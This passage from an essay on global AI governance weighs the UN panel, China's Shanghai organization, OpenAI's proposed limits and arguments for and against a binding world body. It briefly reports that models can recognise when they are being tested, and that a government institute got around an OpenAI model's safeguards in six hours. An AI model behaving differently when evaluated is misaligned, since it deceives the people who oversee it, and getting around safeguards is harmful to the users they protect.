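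States also disagree about how dangerous AI is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to halt AI development. Bayer would therefore limit the agency to catastrophes that every government wants to avoid. Belfield hopes that shared testing of models will produce evidence that governments can agree on, though this is less certain because models can recognise when they are being tested.

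Conditional access to chips does not require every country to agree, because an importing country may accept inspections just to get the hardware. But the supplying countries must be convinced, since they lose a sale each time they refuse a customer.

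## The United Nations, Chinese and American plans for a world AI body

Governments have not adopted any of the researchers' designs. As of early December 2026, the United Nations has a scientific panel and an annual meeting on AI, and China has signed up 37 other countries to a cooperation organization in Shanghai. OpenAI has proposed an American-led body that would include China. None of the new bodies can inspect a data centre or punish a developer.

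### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created both UN bodies in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They publish a yearly report on the evidence about AI, much as the IPCC does for the climate, but under the resolution they may not prescribe policies. The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI.

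The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Each country has one vote in the Assembly and none has a veto, so the United States could not stop the appointments. But the panel cannot force companies to disclose anything, and American companies own many of the most capable models. For information about those models, it has to rely on published research and whatever the companies choose to share.

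The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is open to every UN member, and companies, researchers and campaigners also take part. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not vote on rules.

The panel released its preliminary report in Geneva. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, write that the report showed an urgent need for guardrails, with evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. They are sympathetic to the panel, since they work for the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a campaign group that had urged the UN to create one. The harms they cite are already happening, and national laws could deal with many of them, whereas the case for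 a binding world body depends more on catastrophes that have not happened yet.

The UN's plans depend on voluntary contributions. In Geneva the secretary-general, António Guterres, announced a Global Fund for AI to help poorer countries. He had set a target of $3 billion for it that February. The UN can hardly pay for this itself. In January 2026 Guterres warned that it faced financial collapse because members had not paid their dues, and the United States owed the most.

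### Guterres's one-year deadline

Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Shortly before the leaders met, one of the candidates to succeed Guterres called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A secretary-general can put such an idea on the agenda but cannot impose it. Candidates also need the Security Council's support, and the United States and China can each veto them.

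On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked governments to spend no more than a year developing a framework for managing AI risks and to set up independent, credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as calling AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind".

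"Oversight" could mean anything from reading companies' reports to sending inspectors into their data centres. A year is probably enough time to negotiate a reporting system but far too short to negotiate inspections. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which contains no sanctions, and they still have not finished its annex. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to run almost the whole negotiation.

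Two months before the summit, Finlay (2026) argued in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* that governments did not need to start with a new plan, because the roadmap for dealing with AI's risks was "already in our hands".

Much of the Bridgetown summit concerned access to AI. Its closing statement, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They also asked for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but that proposal is much vaguer.

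The pools could be large enough to matter for safety. If the whole $3 billion that Guterres wants for his fund were spent on chips, with nothing left for buildings or electricity, it would buy about 96,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Each of five regions would get about 19,000. At the speed assumed earlier, one regional pool could train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about 15 days. A pool would therefore need rules on what its users may train.

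A pool would also be a good way to enforce the rules because, like the fund in the ten-state example, it holds something members want and can withhold it from a country that breaks them. Xinhua's account of the summit mentions no such condition. Even if there were one, the countries that depended on the pool would mostly be those least able to build frontier AI on their own.

### China's organization in Shanghai

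China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

The first signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, as Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports. Signing an agreement does not normally bring it into force for a country. China was the first member to ratify this one, and its legislature voted to do so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law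 against cross-border corruption* (2026).

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 of WAICO's members in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The list includes no EU country, nor the United States, Britain, Japan or India. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 have nearly half of the world's population. Based on national population figures, the share is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

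Any state may join the organization. A Council of members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. SESEC reports that the organization is still settling its leadership and governance. Neither SESEC nor the Chinese ministry describes how the Council votes, how members share costs, or any power to inspect or penalise members.

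WAICO's priorities suggest that it does not need such powers yet. It is supposed to train people in developing countries, match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source development and support the UN's work on AI. A government that joins can expect help with AI and apparently gives up very little, which explains how China could get from a proposal to a signing ceremony in less than a year. The negotiations that led to the IAEA took almost three years, and governments had to agree on what inspectors could do.

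The organization might still influence AI rules. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. A country whose engineers train in Shanghai and whose ministries run Chinese models may find it easiest to adopt Chinese technical standards too. SESEC leaves open whether this will happen, but if it does, China will influence those countries' rules without formal power to bind them.

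Some Chinese researchers would like WAICO to do much more. Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that it should set binding safety standards for civilian AI, monitor compliance and settle disputes. He cites the IAEA's inspections as a model but warns that its members often reach deadlock. He therefore thinks governments should begin with a general treaty and add stricter obligations in later protocols. Governments did this to protect the ozone layer, agreeing on a general convention in 1985 and on limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. But nobody has shown that WAICO's members would accept majority votes on stricter limits, as the protocol's members did.

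China presents its organization as a support for the UN, and Guterres attended the signing ceremony. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, also favours a framework centred on the UN and lists WAICO among China's contributions to AI governance. The two projects can coexist easily while both concentrate on research, training and access. They would be harder to combine if each began to set safety standards.

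### American companies and their government

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI and respond quickly when circumstances change. He had made a similar proposal with two colleagues in 2023.

In May, OpenAI expressed support for a US-led body that would include China. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relied on a Bloomberg report. The article doesn't mention a voting rule, budget or penalties. Sharing information about risks is the easiest of these tasks, because a company gives up little by warning a rival about a fault that both may have.

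American leadership is likely to be the main difficulty. China would have to accept a junior position in a field where it is the second-largest power, and two months later it founded an organization with its own headquarters. OpenAI's version would by design give the United States the dominant role that Skobel'tsyn expected it to have in practice in the world agency proposed in 1946. The superintelligence treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids this problem by giving the two countries joint control.

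A body led by the United States also needs an American government that wants to lead it. The day after Altman spoke in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who headed the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He had taken the same position at the Security Council in September 2025. The self-regulation agreement that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is consistent with that view. It is not a treaty and does not bind developers in other countries.

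The United States does cooperate with other governments on AI when the arrangement leaves it free to act. Under President Joe Biden it helped set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024, in which government institutes test models together. China was not a founding member. In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a declaration with Japan, South Korea and other partners on securing the supply of chips and minerals for AI. Neither arrangement has binding powers. But the members of Pax Silica include several countries whose companies dominate the chip supply chain, so a group of this kind could in principle apply the export conditions that Belfield proposed.

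### Limits agreed between companies

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed starting with the companies. The leading laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

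They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. The formula is:

Perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would set a minimum score that no company could go below without further safeguards. More efficient training methods would not make this limit obsolete, as they would a compute threshold. An outside examiner could also calculate the score with little computation, using a text that the developer had never seen.

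Anthropic replied on 4 December through Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem, but argued that perplexity does not reflect much of what makes a model capable. He also thought the measure was easy to manipulate and likely to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That training can make a model much better at breaking into computers, for example, without making it better at predicting the next word, so a company could build a more dangerous model while staying within the limit.

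Other problems would remain even with a better measure. Companies that agree to hold back their products might need an exemption from competition law, and if two laboratories agreed on a limit, a third would gain by ignoring it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put forward his own three-stage plan for restraining the industry in September, so the two companies agree that some restraint is desirable, but they have not agreed on who would check it.

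### Who could inspect or punish?

| Sponsor | What exists | What has been announced | What has only been suggested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Nations | Scientific panel; yearly dialogue | Global Fund for AI; a network for building AI capacity | Framework with independent oversight; regional chip pools |
| China | Agreement with 38 founding members, ratified by China | Council and Secretariat in Shanghai | Binding standards and compliance monitoring |
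| United States and its companies | Network of government institutes; self-regulation agreement | No world body | American-led body including China; capability limits |

Within the UN, only the Security Council could order inspections or sanctions over AI, and it imposed both on Iraq in 1991. It would first have to decide that an AI project threatened international peace. The United States and China could each veto the order, so the Council could act only against a developer that neither wanted to protect.

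National governments are much better able to enforce rules by law. The United States can block chip exports, China can regulate the companies on its territory, and the European Commission can demand information from developers that sell in the EU and fine them. But none of these powers lets American and Chinese inspectors into each other's laboratories.

In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI version of the IAEA unlikely. He argues that verifying a comprehensive ban would be almost technically impossible, given how secret advanced projects may be and how many people use the technology. This overstates the difficulty for large training runs but is fair for copies of finished models. Russia has joined the organization in Shanghai, whose published plans do not include verification.

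## The arguments for and against a global body with binding powers

No world body can inspect an AI laboratory or punish its owner, and people disagree about whether one should be able to. Many of the arguments are older than the AI proposals and apply equally to engineered diseases or nuclear weapons.

### If mass destruction became easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial, and a few, such as nuclear weapons, have been dangerous but so far survivable. He asks what would happen if somebody drew a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs require kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, but if they had required only a battery, some glass and a piece of metal, any capable student could have destroyed a city.

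Bostrom's argument has three premises:

1. If technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely under present political conditions.
2. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual who wants to cause mass destruction.
3. Governments cannot reliably make one another cooperate when vital interests are at stake.

He concludes that general protection against devastation would require much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

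Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if they could, whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each made one attempt and a single success were fatal, the police would need about a 99.999% chance of stopping each attempt to have a 90% chance of stopping them all. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace of cameras and microphones, with AI checking the recordings. This would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output.

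Bostrom treats the first premise as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says the danger is a reason to want these institutions, but not that the world should build them. He doubts governments would have time to act if they waited until a black ball appeared, since a treaty can take decades and they might have only days of warning. But a surveillance system kept ready for an emergency would be what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

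In this argument, a world body is necessary because the fatal attempt could succeed in any one country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy. If each of 190 states were 99% likely to keep adequate controls, the chance that all of them did would be only 15%. If a world body raised each state's reliability to 99.9%, that chance would rise to 83%.

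That calculation assumes the body can improve the worst performers, but binding powers alone may not be enough. A vote will not provide a secure laboratory to a government that cannot afford one, and a hostile government may ignore the vote, as North Korea ignored the IAEA. The weakest-link argument is also less urgent for frontier AI than for diseases as long as training takes thousands of chips and only a few countries have enough of them, but it will become stronger if training gets cheap.

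Strict rules can also lead people to hide what they are doing. Gomes cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. Hiding a frontier training run is much harder than hiding chatbot use at work, but hiding a copy of a finished model is about as easy.

### Would voluntary rules be enough?

Another argument for binding powers is based on competition. Safeguards take time and money, so a developer that skips them gains on its rivals. Some developers will therefore break a promise to use safeguards if nobody can force them to keep it. Because developers compete across borders, supporters conclude that the rules must be global as well as binding.

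There is reasonable evidence that voluntary rules fall short. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that more organisations had responsible-AI policies and more countries had safety institutes, but that this work was uneven and lagged behind the spread of AI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around an OpenAI model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on the company's claim.

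However, a national law could have required that test. A global rule is necessary only if governments also compete by relaxing their laws to attract or protect companies. The EU's hesitation over American tariffs suggests that they sometimes do. But California has regulated its AI companies more strictly than most of the world has, so governments can resist this pressure.

### A federation with a short list of powers

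World federalists want to go beyond an agency and create a world federation that would deal only with a defined set of global problems and leave everything else to nations. Their movement dates from the 1930s and 1940s and has recently revived, partly through the Young World Federalists, a group founded in 2019. The federation would derive its authority from both its member nations and the world's people as citizens. Federalists argue that because national governments would survive, the federation could control shared dangers without the risk of tyranny that a unitary world state would bring. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk in favour of global governance, Hughes (2008) reminded critics who feared government that anarchy has risks too.

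Listing a central government's powers limits it only if somebody can enforce those limits. The US Congress used highway money to get states to adopt a national drinking age, and the principle of subsidiarity has rarely stopped the EU from acting. The Soviet constitution gave the republics in its federation the right to leave, but one party controlled them all. In Germany, Hitler abolished the state parliaments a year after he took office.

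Switzerland, Canada and Australia have remained free federations for more than a century. They have written lists of powers too, but their states or provinces also have their own elections, taxes and police, which probably protect them better than the lists do. A world federation would need to leave these to its member countries. Its list of powers might still be hard to keep short if it included AI, which companies and governments now use in almost every field.

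### Would a world government ever fall?

The economist Bryan Caplan set out the main case against world government in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, without being overthrown by a popular revolt. Their systems softened because later leaders, such as Nikita Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Mikhail Gorbachev, were less committed to total control. Caplan thinks these leaders moderated largely because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime that cut itself off from such comparisons would stagnate and fall behind its rivals.

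Caplan concludes that a world government that became totalitarian could last far longer than any totalitarian regime so far, because it would have no rivals to envy or fear. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might guard against totalitarianism better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later decayed, there would be no free country outside it.

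Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He would lower the figure to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. He admits that these numbers are guesses. They also conflict with his claim elsewhere in the chapter that world government is "likely" to emerge over a few centuries. If world government had even a 50% chance of emerging, a 25% risk in that case would make the overall risk at least 12.5%, rather than 5%.

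Caplan is partly right about the history. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that totalitarian regimes usually collapse through war, resistance or failed succession, and war requires an outside enemy. But North Korea has survived for more than 75 years next to a much richer and freer South Korea. Rivals are therefore less dependable protection than Caplan suggests, and losing them would make less difference. *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, starting with gaining control of a great power or a hypothetical world government.

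Caplan's argument is much weaker against an inspection agency. He warns that a world environmental agency strong enough to do its job would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and could grow into a political union. The IAEA has inspected countries for almost seventy years without acquiring an army or the power to tax, and the EU, his main example of gradual union, let Britain leave. The danger would be greater if the agency itself operated the world's most capable AI, since it could use that AI against its members.

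Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. On his figures, a single world government adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of totalitarianism, so to be worthwhile it would have to reduce the risk of something equally bad by at least that much. An agency that added one point would have to reduce that other risk by only one point.

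### One mistake everywhere

A world regulator could also do damage without becoming a tyranny. Regulators make mistakes, and people often discover them by comparing places with different rules. California's rule on models used only internally, for example, makes a gap in the EU's AI Act easier to see. If one rule applied everywhere, there would be nothing to compare it with, so a mistake could last indefinitely. Bostrom himself warns that a world order might have a "single point of failure", and Caplan lists the chance to compare policies among the benefits of competition between governments.

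Countries can learn by comparing their policies when a failed policy mostly harms the country that tried it, but this is too dangerous a way to learn about engineered viruses, which could spread across borders. The members of the ozone treaty also tightened their rules several times on scientific advice, without a rival treaty to learn from. If a world body set only a minimum standard, countries could still experiment with stricter ones.

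### Consent and the power of the strongest

People generally expect a say in the rules they must obey. A world body would struggle to give them one, because every way of counting votes is unfair to somebody. If each country had one vote, the 97 smallest members of the UN would form a majority with less than 5% of the world's people. If votes were allocated by population, China and India would have about 35% of them and the United States about 4%. If the body adopted the EU's qualified majority rule, which requires support from countries with 65% of the population, China and India could block almost anything with very little help.

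The law professor Ilya Somin argues in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people could not escape a bad world government by moving abroad. He also argues that voters already know too little about national politics and would understand global politics even less. Erik Jones writes in *Europe from Scratch* (2026), edited by Richard Youngs, that even the best institutions achieve little if the people who use them do not believe in them.

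These objections are strong against a body that would govern everyday life, but they matter less for one that would inspect a few dozen data centres under a treaty that national parliaments had approved. The present arrangement also lacks consent, because people in Kenya or Peru have no vote on the risks that American and Chinese developers take.

Formal votes may matter less than who supplies the agency's money, intelligence and technical staff. If a few great powers supply them all, critics expect those powers to direct the agency against their rivals and exempt themselves. In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US spies had worked among the UN arms inspectors in Iraq. The IAEA did show its independence in 2003, when its findings in Iraq contradicted American claims, but the United States invaded anyway. The danger that a great power would ignore an AI agency may therefore be as serious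 as the danger that it would control the agency.

### Why states keep easy promises

Supporters of international law often point out that states keep most of their treaties, even though penalties are rare. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that this may prove little, because the treaties may require little of the states that sign them. They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music funding. She finds that her district's orchestras, which now rehearse far less, make about as few mistakes as those in a rival district that made no cuts. But her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

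States can choose easy treaties in the same way. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. A 5% cut survives if each country would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so larger cuts need longer punishments. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate.

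The arms control examples mostly fit the argument that more ambitious treaties need stronger enforcement. The SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and states broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers that were about 3,000 tons over the limit, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% heavier than announced. A later comparison of environmental agreements found a correlation of 0.74 between how much the agreements required states to change and how strongly they were enforced.

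The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is harder to explain, because it eliminated a whole class of missiles and contained no penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was changing so much that nobody can say what the country would have done without the treaty. They also considered the Montreal Protocol shallow, which was more plausible in 1996 than it is now that China and India have given up CFCs. But the protocol included trade bans and a fund, so its success supports their general claim.

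This argument counts against a world body that relies on promises and reports, and in favor of giving such a body real penalties, if states will accept them. When governments agreed on deeper cuts in trade barriers and founded the World Trade Organization, they made retaliation against a violator automatic unless every member opposed it. However, the penalties stayed automatic only while the strongest member, the United States, tolerated them. In 2019 it disabled the organization's appeal court by blocking new judges, which let losing countries stall rulings again.

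### Stuck rules and departing members

A veto makes it safer for a state to join an international body, but it can also make the body's mistakes permanent. In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf traced this problem to the fact that an existing policy stays in force when members fail to agree on a new one. States that were free to act alone before the common policy existed may have since given up that right. A single government that benefits from an outdated policy can therefore preserve it by vetoing changes.

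His main example was European farm policy, which kept prices high and produced huge surpluses. Consumers paid more for food, and their taxes also paid for governments to store or dispose of the surplus. Magnabosco, Ciappi and colleagues, in *A Union of Unions* (2026), find the same problem in today's EU, where abolishing the unanimity rule itself requires unanimity. A state can also trade its veto for something else, as Hungary did when it wanted EU money.

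Governments can escape the joint decision trap. Scharpf noted that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher won policy changes by threatening to leave. The EU began a serious reform of its farm policy in 1992. Scharpf's later *No exit from the joint decision trap?* analysed how a German commission set up in 2003 failed to reform Germany's federal system. A reform did pass in 2006.

Delays of that length would undermine AI rules. If training methods keep improving at the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a compute limit left unchanged for two years would allow developers to train models that would have needed nine times as much compute when the limit was set. A country whose companies wanted to train such models could veto any reduction in the limit. Members could avoid this by having the limit fall every year unless a majority votes to stop it.

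Under majority voting, by contrast, which the ozone treaty allows for tightening limits on substances it already covers, a state that loses an important vote may leave. The states with the most to lose are often the ones an agency most needs. If the United States left an AI agency over such a vote, the agency would supervise at most a quarter of the computing power in the world's AI clusters.

The International Monetary Fund keeps the United States, its largest member, by giving it about 16.5% of the votes and requiring 85% for the biggest decisions. The United States can therefore block those decisions alone, which is the problem Scharpf identified. The alternative is to penalize countries that leave, as the ozone treaty does with its trade bans, but few countries could afford to impose such bans on the United States.

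### Doing without a world body

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, argued that a policy adopted only at world level would not create enough trust among citizens and companies. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), she instead recommended polycentric governance, in which cities, regions, countries and other groups act, monitor the results and learn from one another. Her earlier research had shown that communities sharing fisheries, forests or water often make rules and discipline their own members.

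Cole (2015) notes in *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* that interest in the polycentric approach grew because world climate talks were making little progress. The approach suits a total-effort risk such as climate change, where every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided helps. Subsidies in a few countries, notably Germany and China, helped make solar panels cheap for everybody. But world emissions from fossil fuels have continued to rise since 2009, and precautions taken by many cities cannot compensate for carelessness at a single laboratory working with a deadly virus.

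As a compromise, willing states can form a club and agree on binding rules without waiting for the most reluctant country, and others can join later. Magnabosco and colleagues favour such groups within the EU, but warn that governments have usually formed them without consulting the public and that poorer states could be left out permanently. For frontier AI, a club of just the United States and China would cover about 90% of the computing power in AI clusters, but those two countries are also among the least willing to let each other's inspectors in.

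Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on limiting the damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those improvements. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt.

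Resilience includes repairing software before attackers exploit it and producing vaccines quickly. A comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that responds to Bostrom, points out that good vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections make the outbreak shrink. A country that invests in such measures protects itself even if its neighbours do nothing, so it has much less reason to wait for a treaty. But resilience would help little in a nuclear war, and a fast enough attack could do its damage before anyone could respond.

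### What would count against each position

| Position | Evidence that would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Some technologies require global governance (Bostrom) | Defences keep pace with new means of mass destruction |
| The weakest link requires a world minimum standard | Accidents in lax countries stay contained, or binding standards fail to improve the worst performers |
| Voluntary rules fail under competition | Companies keep expensive safety promises for years while rivals do not |
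| A limited federation is safe (world federalists) | Federal governments usually outgrow their listed powers, even with independent courts |
| World government would make tyranny permanent (Caplan) | Tyrannies often outlast free and prosperous neighbours, or collapse without outside influence |
| A single regulator cannot correct its errors | Sole regulators regularly find and reverse their own mistakes |
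| A world body would lack consent | People in outvoted countries accept decisions they opposed |
| Great powers would capture it | The body rules against its main funders, and they comply |
| Deep cooperation needs enforcement (Downs and colleagues) | States keep a costly agreement for decades without any penalty for cheating |
| Unanimity preserves bad policies (Scharpf) | Members with a veto often give up policies that benefit them |
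| Majority rule drives out powerful states | Powerful states stay after losing votes on vital interests |
| Many local efforts can replace a world body (Ostrom) | Local efforts multiply while the total harm keeps growing |
| Clubs of willing states are enough | Dangerous activity moves to countries outside the club |
| Resilience is the better investment | Attacks repeatedly spread faster than defenders can respond |

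Governments can collect much of this evidence at little risk, such as by checking whether companies keep their safety promises. But a catastrophe would be the decisive evidence for Bostrom's argument, and a world tyranny that nobody could remove would be the decisive evidence for Caplan's. Governments therefore have to act on both arguments before they can test them, which favours powers they can later take back. However, violators can more easily wait out such powers, as critics said of the limits on Iran.
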